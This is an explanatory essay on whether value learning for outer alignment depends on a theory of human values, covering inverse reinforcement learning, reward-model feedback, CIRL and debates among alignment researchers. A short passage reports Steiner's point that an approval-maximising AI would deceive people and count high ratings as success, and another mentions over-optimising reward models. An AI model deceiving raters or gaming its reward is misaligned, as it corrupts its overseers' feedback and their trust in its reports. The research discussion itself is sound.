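# Which human properties value learning depends on, and whether understanding them is the bottleneck for outer alignment

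## What value learning asks for, and what counts as a needed human property

Value learning is a proposal to have an artificial intelligence infer what people value from evidence such as choices, statements and text, and act on the result, rather than pursue an aim written by hand. A kitchen robot that notices which dishes a family finishes, and cooks those more often, does this on a very small scale. How well the proposal can work depends on the people as well as the learner. Some facts about human beings make their values easier to infer, and there are others that any learner must take into account to avoid drawing wrong conclusions.

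### Choosing a target and hitting it

To train a machine learning model, engineers specify an objective, which is a numerical score, and a training algorithm adjusts the model until it scores well. This can fail in two places, which *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) named the outer and inner alignment problems.

Outer alignment is the problem of choosing an objective that would be good for people if an AI fully pursued it. In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Hubinger (2020) asks: if training did produce a model that tried to optimise the objective, "would we like that model?" *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) gives the example of a self-driving car, which people want to drive safely and comfortably. Nobody knows how to express all of that as a formula for training to minimise.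 A formula that penalised only collisions would give a perfect score to a car that never left the garage.

Inner alignment is the problem of getting the trained AI to pursue the chosen objective and not some other goal. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that earns reward for reaching doors, in mazes where every door is red. In a new maze with blue doors and red objects, it may head for the red objects because it learned a different goal that fit the training mazes equally well, even though the reward was correct.

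Value learning addresses the outer problem. Even a perfect account of what people value would not settle whether a trained system pursued it. The two problems overlap a little, because a learner's model of human values is also a product of training and can pick up the wrong pattern, much as the agent did with red.

### What the learner sees and what it assumes

A preference is a person's ranking of one option against another, as when Ben prefers tuna to anchovies. A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that the preferred outcome always gets the higher number, say 2 for tuna and 1 for anchovies. De Font-Reaulx (2025) points out in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* that the numbers represent only the ranking, so 100 and 7 would do as well. (In a cardinal utility function, the gaps between the numbers also represent how much more Ben likes one option than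 the other.) A utility function exists only if the preferences are consistent. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A has preferences but no utility function, because no numbers satisfy $u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A)$.

Inverse reinforcement learning is the standard technical method for inferring values from behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning searches for behaviour that gets a high total score from a given reward function, which scores what an agent does. Inverse reinforcement learning uses an agent's behaviour to infer the reward function the agent is pursuing. For example, it would infer that Ben values anchovies from an observation of him taking a can of them off the shelf.

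He may not, because the same act fits a man who wants tuna and believes that the can contains tuna, as de Font-Reaulx notes. If the learner already knows that Ben hates anchovies, it has reason to suspect a mistake, but it must have learned that from something other than this act. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separate two difficulties. The first is ambiguity. Many reward functions $R$ produce the same pattern of behaviour $\pi$, so the learner cannot tell them apart by observing $\pi$. The second is misspecification. To infer $R$ from $\pi$, the learner must assume some rule by which people's values and beliefs produce their behaviour. This assumption is its human model, and if the model is false, the inference can be false too. Most algorithms use a simple model in which people choose what is best for them,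 with some random noise. Skalse and Abate observe that building a complete and correct model would amount to answering many of the main questions of cognitive science and behavioural psychology.

Much of the manner of commercial chatbots comes from another technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, revised September 2026) describes three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow users' questions. They then collect human judgements about which answers are better and use them to train a reward model, a program that scores answers to predict those judgements. Finally, they adjust the language model until its answers score highly. In the second step, for example, a rater might compare a blunt and a warm reply to someone panicking about a presentation, and pick the warm one. The method is now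 one part of a longer process that also includes imitation of example answers and training on tasks whose results a computer can check.

Feedback training has a human model as well, though it is easy to miss. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) names the usual one, the Bradley–Terry model. If $r(y)$ is the score of an answer $y$, the chance that a rater prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

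$$P(y_1 \text{ over } y_2) = \frac{e^{r(y_1)}}{e^{r(y_1)} + e^{r(y_2)}}.$$

Two answers with equal scores are equally likely to be chosen, and when the scores differ by about 1.1, the higher-scoring answer is chosen three times in four. The formula assumes that a single number per answer lies behind all the choices and that everything else is noise. It also covers only preferences between answers on a screen, which are much narrower than preferences about the state of the world. Lambert treats the resulting reward as at best a proxy for the real objective and warns that a model can over-optimise it.

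### Content and structure

A person's values have content, which is what the person values, and structure, which is what sort of object those values are and how they relate to beliefs, to choices and to one another. Suppose Ana wants to live in a quiet village and Tom wants to live in the middle of a large city. Their values have opposite content, but the same kind of representation, a ranking of places to live, fits both.

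A designer can leave the content of a person's values to the data, but some of the structure has to be chosen first, because it limits what the learner can conclude. A program that can only output a utility function will produce one for anybody, including someone with circular preferences. The structure also determines what information the learner can record. As de Font-Reaulx complains, a utility function can record that someone prefers A to B, but not that she wants A for the sake of B.

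A structural theory of values would be an account of this structure that lets a learner represent any person's values, whatever their content. It would be neutral between villages and cities. A survey of what people hold dear, however thorough, would not be such a theory, because it supplies content. The line between structure and content is not perfectly sharp. That a person can have conflicting values is structure, and which of Ana's values conflict is content, but the number of competing drives in a normal human could count as either.

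### No agreed account of values

By early 2019, AI safety researchers had proposed many structures for human values and settled on none. In *Literature Review*, Turchin and Denkenberger collected what 22 authors had written about the nature of human values. They included only people who thought superintelligent AI was both possible and dangerous, with an exception or two, and arranged the theories along two scales. The first runs from simple theories, in which values consist of two drives, survival and reproduction, to complex ones, in which values are a web of associations between every concept a person has and the rewards that went with it. The second runs from behaviourist theories, in which values appear only in behaviour such as choice or approval, to internalist ones, in which values exist in the brain whether or not anyone extracts them.

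Researchers disagreed widely about how to define human values. Paul Christiano suggested that an AI take whichever action a person would rate highest after long consideration, which replaces values with approval. Gopal Sarma and Nick Hay broke human values down into emotional systems that all mammals share, human cognition, and several millennia of culture. Can Eren Sezener modelled them as an arbitrarily complex reward function. Eric Drexler doubted that any definition would be generally accepted, whereas Vanessa Kosoy conjectured that a simple mathematical theory of imperfect rationality would specify values well enough for practical use. Stuart Armstrong, who holds that value learning cannot succeed without a theory of values, proposed several different ones.

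Turchin and Denkenberger conclude that consistency, experimental support and a large literature are not enough to identify the correct theory, since rival theories can have them too. They infer that human values are hard to define and that the field needs a higher-level theory to choose between the candidates. The survey is convincing as a record of where the field stood, but this inference is weaker. Some of the 22 theories were meant to answer different questions. Christiano proposed approval as a substitute target, and Sarma and Hay offered the mammalian systems as a first guess for a learner to refine. Turchin and Denkenberger also classify the theories without testing them against one another, so the survey doesn't show whether the question is hard or whether few people had yet worked on it.

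Later reviews found little agreement on definitions. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, examined 172 papers and judged their definitions of value alignment "diverse and often shallow". Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, report that 79% of the 94 papers they reviewed neither define nor describe values. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), researchers usually get around this difficulty by defining values in terms of preferences.

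### When value learning needs a human property

Without an agreed theory it is still possible to take one property at a time and ask whether value learning depends on it. Three questions settle most of the matter:

- If people have the property, what could a learner infer from it?
- What fails if people lack it, or if they have it and the learner ignores it?
- How far do people actually have it?

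Attitude to risk is a convenient test case. A homeowner pays £300 a year for a policy that would rebuild her house after a fire. The house is worth £200,000 to her and the chance of a fire is one in a thousand, so her expected loss is £200. If the learner models people as risk-averse and has separate evidence of what the house is worth to her, it can use the extra £100 to estimate how strongly she dislikes risk, which will be useful when it helps with her pension. If it models her as indifferent to risk, it must infer that losing the house would cost her at least £300,000, and it will turn down, on her behalf, a £250,000 offer for the house that she would have been glad to accept. On the third question, Skalse and Abate cite decades of behavioural research showing that people are often sensitive to risk, while most work on inverse reinforcement learning assumes that they are neutral.

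The answer to the second question is a matter of degree because, as Skalse and Abate stress, no model of humans will ever be free of error outside very narrow domains. It depends on whether a slightly wrong model yields slightly wrong values or wildly wrong ones. If the values are only slightly wrong, designers can accept a rough account of the property.

Which human properties are needed also depends on how much the learner has to do. Turchin and Denkenberger report a distinction by Rohin Shah between narrow value learning, which produces wanted behaviour in one domain, and ambitious value learning, which tries to find the underlying values so that an AI can judge new situations and do better than people would. A program that only has to copy a good driver can copy her small mistakes too, so nobody needs to identify them. A program meant to drive better than she does has to distinguish those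 mistakes from her other habits. Ambitious value learning can therefore depend on a human property that narrow value learning can ignore.

Properties that pass the test play one of two roles. Some make values learnable. If people err in regular ways, a learner can correct for the errors. If people and the learner sort the world into the same concepts, a few examples can convey what a person means. If values are orderly and derive from a compact source, the learner can infer the ones it never sees. This last property matters a lot because people can demonstrate only a small part of what they care about. In de Font-Reaulx's notation, $V$ is all of a person's values and $S$ is the part that person manages to communicate. A learner can match all of $S$ and still have no basis for inferring the rest of $V$ unless some pattern connects them.

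The learner must be able to represent certain other properties, or it will get the target wrong. These include conflict within a person, change over time, and any values that are not rankings. Suppose a woman ate meat at dinner for ten years and has been a vegetarian for the two years since. A learner that assumes one fixed ranking would find that she ate meat at five dinners out of six. Using the Bradley–Terry formula, it would score meat about 1.6 points above vegetarian food and serve her meat. More detailed records of the same twelve years would only make it more confident in this mistake, because no fixed ranking describes her.

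The answer to the third question therefore has opposite implications for the two kinds of property. If people have little of a property that makes values learnable, value learning is harder and a better algorithm can only partly compensate, whereas having little of a property that complicates the target would help, because a simpler representation would then be enough. Kaj Sotala's objections to the utility function, which Turchin and Denkenberger list, concern both learnability and representation. He objects that it gives no way to extend existing values to new cases, which is a problem for learnability. He also objects that it handles inner conflict badly and leaves out change and a person's inner experience, which are limits on what it can represent.

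Regular errors can play both roles. They help a learner that models them, but a learner that takes every choice at face value will treat them as things the person wants.

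## The argument that the obstacle is understanding values, not learning algorithms

A designer who tells a learner to take choices at face value has already assumed something about how choices relate to values. In late 2018 Stuart Armstrong argued that better learning algorithms would never show the designer which assumption to make, because the missing piece is a theory of what human values are. Two other alignment researchers, Gordon Seidoh Worley (2020), in *Deconfusing Human Values Research Agenda v1*, and Charlie Steiner, in a research plan of 2022, later made cases that overlap with his. Put together, the argument has four premises:

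1. Every value learner assumes some link between a person's values and the evidence for them.
2. Links that agree in ordinary life come apart in the situations a powerful AI would create.
3. More data or more computing power cannot choose between the links.
4. Choosing between them takes a theory of what values are.

Critics of the argument accept that a learner needs some assumption, and they mostly accept that behaviour alone cannot supply it. They dispute whether choosing the assumption requires a theory. They also point out that the second premise is conditional, since the divergence does serious damage only if somebody builds an AI that takes the world far from ordinary life while pursuing a fixed target.

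### Premise 1: every learner assumes a link

Armstrong sorts the proposed links into four kinds. The first, revealed preference, infers values from behaviour by assuming that people are roughly rational. For example, when Garry Kasparov played the chess computer Deep Blue, it is natural to assume that he was trying to win, not trying to lose and playing superb chess by accident. The second relies on what people say they value. The third treats regret, surprise and joy as signs that things have gone worse or better than the person wanted. The fourth, called indirect normativity, defines someone's values as the output of a procedure, such as whatever an idealised version of that person would conclude after long reflection.

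Kasparov's moves alone can't rule out the strange reading that he wants to lose, because a perfect player who wants to win would make the same moves as a player who wants to lose but always picks the worst move for that goal. Rohin Shah, the alignment researcher behind the Alignment Newsletter, doubts much of the rest of Armstrong's argument but accepted this point on the podcast AXRP (2020). He added that a system trained only to match human behaviour, with no further assumptions, would produce nonsense when it tried to separate people's goals from their planning.

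A language model trained to imitate what people write about right and wrong also relies on a link between values and text, even though it contains no formula for one. Steiner argues that such a model does not distinguish people's values from the output of their thinking. Treating the two as the same is a crude link, since it counts people's ignorance as part of what they want. In Steiner's example, the model might not endorse the concrete steps that lead to a cure for cancer, because people would not know to endorse them.

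So the premise is secure, though it leaves open how much harm a slightly wrong assumption does.

### Premise 2: the links come apart away from ordinary life

Armstrong compares the links to weather instruments. In a town with only two kinds of weather, bright sun and snowstorms, air pressure, wind speed, cloud cover and temperature all change together, so residents can use any one of them in place of the others. On a calm, overcast day, the readings no longer match. It is a mistake to ask which reading is the true one, because the instruments always measured different things.

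Much the same is true of evidence about human values. Someone who regrets a choice usually complains about it and avoids making it again, so regret, speech and behaviour agree. But suppose an AI invents a pill that makes a man permanently content with a job he finds pointless. He says in advance that he would never take it, but one bad night he does, and afterwards he has no regrets because the pill works. His conclusions on idealised reflection may depend on whether the reflection starts from his views before or after the pill. A learner could have tracked speech, behaviour, regret and idealised reflection for years, found them in near-perfect agreement, and still have no basis for ranking them now that they conflict.

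Keeping the AI away from all unfamiliar situations would not help, because people want some of them. Armstrong's example is a world without absolute poverty, which is very different from the conditions in which anyone learned how choices, words and feelings are related.

The methods also fail in ordinary conditions. Some of the Chicago White Sox were trying to lose in 1919, witnesses and politicians misstate their values, and people pay to be frightened by films. Observers usually know when to discount such evidence, but Armstrong sees two problems with relying on their judgment. First, nobody can write down the rule they use, since knowing intuitively when someone is being honest is very different from having a definition that a programmer could use. Second, people disagree about the cases. Some economists deny that mental illness exists, and would presumably classify a psychiatric symptom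 as a preference.

This argument rests on examples, not experiments, but the examples are enough to show that the links can diverge. How far they would diverge under a real AI depends on what sort of AI it is. Shah made this point in December 2018, when he discussed Armstrong's essay in the Alignment Newsletter's *Developing a theory of values to solve extrapolation issues*. He strongly agreed that designers should not mix such methods to infer a static picture of human preferences and then have an AI optimise it over the long term. He proposed not building that kind of AI and looking for other designs that are just as useful. On this reading, the divergence is as much a reason to avoid one kind of system as it is to look for a theory of values.

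Shah later defended this position in the comments on Worley's agenda. He said that his friends are as confused about human values as he is, yet a superintelligent AI that resembled them "sounds broadly fine". Worley replied with Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking its target once somebody optimises hard for the measure. He argued that friends who are only roughly aligned do little damage because people are not very effective. Shah then asked whether a friend who became ten times more intelligent would make the world better or worse. Worley expected the friend to make it worse, and cited rulers whose intentions he took to be good, including Stalin, who collectivised farms, and Tokugawa Iemitsu, who closed off Japan. Shah objected that Worley was asserting the strength of Goodhart's law without arguing for it.

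The rulers are weak evidence because they had far more power than other people but no more foresight, whereas the friend in Shah's question would gain both, as Worley acknowledged. They also faced very little correction, which a designer could address without a theory of values. But the analogy with friends is imperfect too, because Shah trusts his friends partly because he knows how humans work in general, and he has no such knowledge of an AI. He suggested substitutes, such as studying what the training process rewards and questioning the system while it is still weak enough for people to understand. A better account of human values would only partly show whether these substitutes are good enough, since that is a question about AI systems.

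### Premise 3: data and computing power do not choose between the links

Steiner's research plan includes a test of whether value learning is held back by a lack of computing power or a lack of understanding. If an engineer with an infinitely fast computer still could not write a satisfactory value learner, the obstacle is conceptual. Steiner thinks the engineer could not.

He supports this with a sketch of the learner he would try to build. The computer first generates a huge variety of predictive models of the world, each with a hypothesis about what some person values. One model might treat "Charlie is dancing" as a basic fact about the world, include the hypothesis that Charlie values dancing, and therefore predict that he will eat, take the bus and then dance. Next, the learner scores the models, favouring those that predict well, are not too complicated and fit a few labelled examples,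 such as a recording of Charlie dancing labelled "good". It then combines the models to rate possible plans and futures. Finally, it adjusts its own scoring rules to fit how the person seems to want to be modelled. If Charlie smokes, a model in which he simply wants cigarettes may predict his behaviour very well, but he may want his smoking to be modelled as an addiction.

An infinitely fast computer can generate the models and check their predictions, but the engineer still has to decide which scoring rules to start with, which of Charlie's choices count as biases, and how his wish to be modelled in a certain way should change the numbers. More recordings of Charlie don't help her, because the model with the desire and the model with the addiction both predict that he will buy cigarettes. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Mindermann and Armstrong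 argue that a general preference for simple explanations does not help either when preferences are inferred from behaviour.

Steiner finds the same gap in two existing methods, where the algorithm is ready to use but the description of the human is missing or false. Delegative reinforcement learning, in which the AI hands risky decisions to human supervisors, works if the supervisors never cause irreversible harm by mistake. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning can cope with irrational people, but only if someone has written down a specific model of their irrationality and specified which events in the world are their actions.

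A designer might try another kind of data, people's judgements about when each method has failed. If they judge that a man is lying about his preferences, the learner could reverse his statement. Armstrong argues that this fails because human judgements about what is rational change with the situation and with how the question is worded, so the corrections themselves need correcting. The designer would then have to find out which people judge best, in what circumstances, and how to present the facts to them impartially, and then automate the result. Armstrong calls this silly. By that stage the designer is assessing the rationality of people's judgements about methods for finding values, and it would be more direct to work out what values are.

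Shah raised a subtler objection in 2019, in a discussion of Armstrong's research agenda. He agreed that an explicit preference learner is difficult to build, but he did not think it would be difficult for a generally capable system to pick up human preferences while learning about everything else. He expected a superintelligent AI to know what people wanted, even if it had no inclination to provide it. Armstrong answered that it would know what people say they want, and what they would agree they want after reflection, but that there is no further fact about "what people want" until somebody adds an assumption.

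The two positions are compatible. Even if a system predicted every human verdict perfectly, its designer would still have to decide which verdicts it should act on. The premise therefore holds in its strict form, but it is harder to say how much it matters. Armstrong grants that different people have similar intuitions about when to discount a statement or a choice. A system that predicts those intuitions well could follow them in most everyday cases without a theory, and today's language models are some evidence that such prediction is feasible. The contentment pill is a harder case, because people's intuitions about it may well conflict.

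### Premise 4: choosing takes a theory

Armstrong reasons that when two methods disagree, the designer needs a further method to decide between them. The right choice is whichever best matches human values in the new situation, and nobody can identify it without a definition of human values. Sotala had already said in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* that the lack of a satisfactory definition hampers the design of value learners, and *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* likewise treats a definition as the minimum an AI would need.

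Worley reaches the same conclusion in three steps. First, building aligned AI probably requires a mathematically precise understanding of the structure of human values, though not of their content. Second, people are confused about that structure. Third, they can't delegate the problem to an AI, because they would already have to understand the structure fairly well to check its answer. The last step makes the argument distinctive, since it responds to the natural suggestion that a sufficiently intelligent machine could do the philosophy.

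Wei Dai, a cryptographer who writes about AI safety, objected to Armstrong that indirect normativity does not belong in a list of methods that agree only in ordinary life. In Paul Christiano's version, a group of simulated people work in an ideal environment to find out, as well as they can, what human values are. Dai asked how anyone could hope to do better if even their conclusions had no connection with human values. Armstrong replied that outsiders can describe some of the procedure's failure modes in advance. The simulated people might succumb to social pressure, or the environment might twist them in ways that nobody predicted. They might also choose a future that looks wonderful on inspection but is terrible to live in. A procedure with known failure modes cannot be used to define human values, but a better understanding of values might allow an automatic check for those failures.

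Another commenter pointed out that the simulated people can also think about failure modes, so they would guard against any that a present-day critic could name. Armstrong doubted this. He had thought of some of the problems himself and did not trust idealised strangers to notice them, or to notice them before altering themselves. Including many different people would help, but it would also make the group's social dynamics more likely to break down.

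This reply is reasonable, but it supports a weaker conclusion than the premise. It shows that before people start such a procedure, they should think carefully about who the participants are, what question they are to answer and how the setup works. It does not show that people must first have a complete theory. When a third commenter made this point, Armstrong agreed, and added that a theory of values is a direct way to settle some of those questions. This makes the theory a useful contribution, whereas the essay had presented it as the correct solution.

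David Manheim, who works on how measures fail under optimisation, suggested in the same discussion using several methods that fail in different ways. For most estimates, he would trust the average of fifty untrained people over the best single forecaster. Armstrong asked what would count as a failure if nobody knows what the methods are meant to measure. Forecasting differs here because a forecaster's question eventually gets an answer that shows who was wrong, while the man with the pill will never get one. Combining methods could still work as a precaution. An AI that acted only when stated wishes, past choices and likely regret all supported the action would pass up many good opportunities, but it would avoid any disaster that at least one of the three indicated.

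In the Alignment Newsletter, Shah said he was not working on a theory of values because one devised now might be specialised to the present situation, as the four methods are, and so might miss future changes. He admitted that this is hard to judge before seeing the theory. A theory of the structure of values would presumably be less exposed to this problem than a survey of their content. But it would still rest on evidence from humans as they have been so far, and nobody could test it on people whom an AI had changed.

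Steiner's test provides much of the support for the third premise, but he rejects Worley's version of the fourth. In his comments on Worley's agenda, he wrote that people can't write down the correct structure of values any more than the correct content, because both are vague for the same reasons. He argued that they need an AI that can learn values without starting from a precise model whose details are filled in from data. If they had good reason to trust the learning process, they could trust the structure it found even if they couldn't verify it. Worley did not reject this, but replied that building a trustworthy process takes some understanding of values. He did not know how much, so he was working as though it required a complete understanding.

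A theory of values, which would describe what people's values are, is easy to confuse with a theory of value learning, which would describe how a system should form and revise its picture of them. The infinite-compute test shows that something conceptual is missing, but either theory could be the missing part. The questions Steiner's sketch depends on are mostly about learning: which rules to start with, and how to let people's wishes revise them.

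Shah proposed a third possibility in the 2019 discussion. He could imagine being confident enough to switch on an AI if he had a good theory of optimisation and agents, and some way to direct the AI's efforts towards trying to help a person. Worley thought that this hid the problem in the idea of what the person wants. Shah replied that it hid a good deal in "optimisation", "try" and "help", but not obviously anything in "want". Even if a good future requires people to work out their preferences eventually, he said, it does not follow that they must do so before they build a superintelligent AI. Worley compared the current understanding of values to the foundations of mathematics around 1900, which worked well enough for everyday use but led to contradictions when pushed further. By the end they agreed that some people should work on a theory and disagreed only about whether one is necessary.

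There is little evidence that outer alignment requires a theory of human values. Worley defends his work as insurance because he would rather have a theory and not need it than need one and not have it. That is a good reason for somebody to do the research, but it does not show that the lack of a theory is what holds outer alignment back, which the bottleneck claim requires.

### Learning to align an AI to anything at all

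Some researchers think the hard part is getting a powerful AI to do any chosen thing safely, and that people can wait to decide what to choose until they know how. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, call these the technical and normative problems of alignment, and note that the normative one has had relatively little attention. A theory of values would not fully settle the normative problem. As Dale and Saad observe, there are sociopaths and sadists, and a theory that represents any person's values would represent theirs as faithfully as anyone else's.

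The standard illustration comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about the risks of superintelligent AI. He imagines asking an AI to put two strawberries on a plate that are identical at the cellular level, without killing everyone as a side effect. According to this argument, engineers who could manage that would have solved the general problem and could then give the AI a better target, perhaps whatever a group of wise philosophers would conclude after a thousand years of thought.

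Armstrong argues that even the strawberry task requires human values. Every action has side effects, and the AI must avoid the large and dangerous ones, but which ones count as large depends on what people care about. Suppose the AI's work shifts the balance of the Earth very slightly, so that in a billion years the planets will have drifted noticeably from their present orbits. Measured by the mass moved, this effect is enormous, and killing every human is trivial by comparison. People don't mind the change in orbits, but an AI that doesn't share their sense of proportion might kill everyone to correct it.

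Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, accepts that a safe AI needs some knowledge of values but denies that it needs all of it. He compares two instructions that Alice might give an AI assistant. In the first, she asks it to help as much as it can while avoiding anything she would find catastrophic, and tells it that doing nothing is always fine when in doubt. In the second, she asks it to turn her preferences into a utility function and maximize it in every situation, however bizarre. He considers the first demanding but manageable, and the second extremely difficult and much more likely to end in disaster if Alice or the assistant makes a mistake. Armstrong suspects that the first would already require so much knowledge of Alice's preferences that the assistant might as well learn the rest. Byrnes replies that an AI could learn the concept of "things people widely regard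 as uncontroversial" by watching many videos, and that directing it to stay within that concept would take about the same effort however complicated the norms are.

Byrnes has the stronger argument in this exchange when it comes to everyday tasks. His assistant fits what *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* calls a minimalist conception of the goal, which is to tie AI to some plausible scheme of human value and avoid unsafe outcomes. Shah holds a similar view, and would have an uncertain AI ask the person it works for to decide. Dai challenged him with cases in which the person is uncertain too. Suppose somebody threatens to create a vast amount of simulated suffering unless Alice hands over most of her resources. If she knew how much such suffering mattered compared with happiness elsewhere, she might be able to disregard the threat, but she doesn't know, and an assistant that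 defers to her can't help. Shah conceded that full knowledge of human values could avert some significant risks here that a merely helpful AI would not.

Manipulation is a problem much closer to ordinary use. Steiner points out that if designers assume people cannot be manipulated, an AI that maximises people's approval will deceive them, and its high ratings will count as success. To rule this out, the designers have to say which of people's apparent preferences the AI should disregard. That is a claim about values, so their choice of training method commits them to a view of the values the AI is meant to learn.

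Beren Millidge, who trained in neuroscience and machine learning, argues that the method of alignment cannot always be cleanly separated from its target, so understanding the target can lead to better or easier methods. He hypothesizes that human values are mainly concepts that people absorb through language and culture, only loosely connected to innate drives. If that is right, a method designed to install a utility function has the wrong kind of target, and a system that has learned from human language may already contain something closer to the right one. Millidge calls the hypothesis speculative and expects many of its details to be wrong. His claim about methods does not depend on those details, but it is weaker than Armstrong's because it supports studying values alongside alignment methods without implying that work on the methods must wait.

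## Telling what people want from the mistakes they make

A graduate student starts writing a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. People attribute this to the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long work will take, rather than to a wish to lose sleep and fail. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) uses this example to show why a value learner would need to account for such biases. A learner that treats people as rational apart from random slips can't determine whether she underestimated the time and wanted to finish earlier, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later. Assuming the wrong bias can do more harm. If the learner assumes that she overvalues short-term rewards, it may infer that she enjoys long nights of writing and delete her draft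 to give her more of them.

Value learning depends on people's errors being regular, and on somebody knowing the pattern well enough to separate the errors from what the person wants. Random errors would average out over many observations, but regular ones don't, so the learner needs a model of them. The behaviour it observes, however, mixes errors with wants.

### Three people who choose cake

Mindermann and Armstrong describe a person as a pair $(p, R)$, where $R$ is a reward function and $p$ is a planner. The planner turns the reward function into behaviour, and it includes all of the person's biases and lapses. The behaviour is a policy $\pi$, which gives the person's action in every situation. A pair fits the behaviour if $p(R) = \pi$, and the learner must infer $R$ from $\pi$.

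Suppose a man picks cake whenever a waiter offers him cake or fruit. At least three pairs fit:

| Explanation | Reward for cake | Reward for fruit | How he chooses | What he would like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational cake-lover | 1 | 0 | Takes the option with the highest score | Cake |
| Perfectly irrational cake-hater | −1 | 0 | Takes the option with the lowest score | Fruit |
| Indifferent man with a fixed habit | 0 | 0 | Takes cake whatever the scores | Either |

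Observing more meals won't help the learner. Mindermann and Armstrong give it perfect knowledge of the man's policy, so it can already predict everything he would do, and it still can't choose between the pairs. Their first theorem shows more generally that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. The proof takes one line, because the planner can ignore the reward and output the observed behaviour. The man's choices are therefore consistent even with his caring only about rainfall.

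This ambiguity is harmful, unlike the one about the size of the numbers, which doesn't change what a person prefers. Mindermann and Armstrong apply a theorem about corrupted rewards by Tom Everitt and colleagues. It concerns regret, the amount by which a result falls short of the best possible one. Whatever the AI does, its regret under some reward function that fits the person's behaviour is at least half of the worst it could have incurred. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out that this kind of ambiguity would not matter in physics, where scientists can use either of two theories of gravity if both always make the same predictions. The three accounts of the man also make the same predictions, but an AI that cooks for him has to choose a meal, and the best choice depends on which account is right.

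### Why simplicity does not pick the true pair

Mindermann and Armstrong argue in three steps that a preference for simple explanations would not exclude the cake-hater, even though he seems contrived. They measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it.

First, if a pair fits, applying its planner to its reward recovers the behaviour, and this takes almost no code. No pair that fits can therefore be much simpler than the behaviour. Second, a programmer who has the behaviour can build all three pairs in the table with a few extra lines. For the cake-lover, she gives a reward of 1 to whatever he does and 0 to everything else, then adds a planner that picks the action with the highest reward. These pairs are therefore about as simple as any pair that fits can be. Third, a reasonable account of a person contains more information, because it has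 to give the size of each bias in each situation. In experiments on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. A full account would have to explain why this effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine, and give how much it varies between people.

The cake-lover looks like the sensible answer only because the example is so small. Applied to a whole life, the same method gives a reward of 1 to every missed deadline and every wrong turn.

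The first two steps are proofs, provided that the programming language can express a few basic operations briefly. Mindermann and Armstrong call the third a conjecture. They support it with evidence that judgements of rationality vary between cultures and individuals, and they note that philosophers and economists have long failed to find a simple rule for inferring wants from behaviour. Even if the conjecture is false, simplicity can't distinguish the best account of what someone wants from its exact opposite, because reversing the sign of both the planner and the reward leaves every prediction unchanged and barely lengthens the program.

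Other definitions of simplicity have similar problems. Some people have suggested that the planner and the reward should be about equally complex. This would exclude all three pairs in the table, but not an account in which the man acts out of habit in half of all situations and perfectly rationally in the rest.

The theorem covers only behaviour, and there may be other evidence of what people want. Mindermann and Armstrong imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, he is betting confidently, and she calls. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to charm him by losing, and have judged from his manner that he has the better hand. An observer who could follow her reasoning would know which it was, but would first have to know which parts of her brain represent cards, winning and Bob, and that requires further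 assumptions.

### A human who knows what she wants

People could also help the learner on purpose. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines value learning as a game between a human and a robot. The reward function stays fixed and only the human knows it, but both players know how probable each candidate was at the start. Both receive the human's reward, so both do better when the human teaches and the robot learns.

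This changes how the robot should interpret her choices. In one of their examples, the human makes two items of stationery, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Say a paperclip is worth 0.52 to her and a staple 0.48. Working alone, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. A robot that started with all values between 0 and 1 equally likely, and inferred only that she prefers paperclips, would estimate a paperclip at 0.75 and make 90 of them, worth 46.8 to her. If she makes one of each instead, she gets only 1.00. A robot that treated this choice as a small mistake would miss the information in it, but one that expects to be taught can infer that she is almost indifferent and make 50 of each, worth 50.

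The framework requires the human to know exactly what she wants and, for the best result, how the robot will interpret her. The student who missed her deadline was not trying to teach anyone. Ten years later, *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) still makes the main assumption, that the human knows the objective from the start. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) relaxes a different assumption, made by earlier methods that allowed for human error, that the person's behaviour is fixed. Its method infers the preferences of someone who is still learning the task and does not require her to be nearly optimal. This covers errors from inexperience, which are common and regular. It helps less with errors that persist despite experience, as when a student underestimates the time her tenth paper will take as badly as she did for her first.

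### How wrong the human model can be

Several researchers have studied how much a false human model distorts the inferred values. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which false models still lead to the correct values when data are unlimited. They studied the three standard models of human behavior. In the optimality model, people always take the best action. In the Boltzmann model, the probability of an action $a$ is proportional to $e^{\beta Q(a)}$, where $Q(a)$ is its long-run value and a higher $\beta$ means fewer mistakes. In the maximum causal entropy model, people trade off reward against randomness in their actions.

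The optimality model tolerates no error. The Boltzmann model tolerates some, and still identifies the best course of action as long as the real person, in every situation, takes the best action more often than any other, however odd her remaining mistakes. But it ranks all the inferior courses of action correctly only if it is wrong about nothing except $\beta$. Likewise, the entropy model gets the full ranking right only if its one mistake is about how random people are.

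These results cover slips but not regular errors. If the student underestimates the work every time, her most frequent choice is the mistaken one, so the guarantee does not apply to her.

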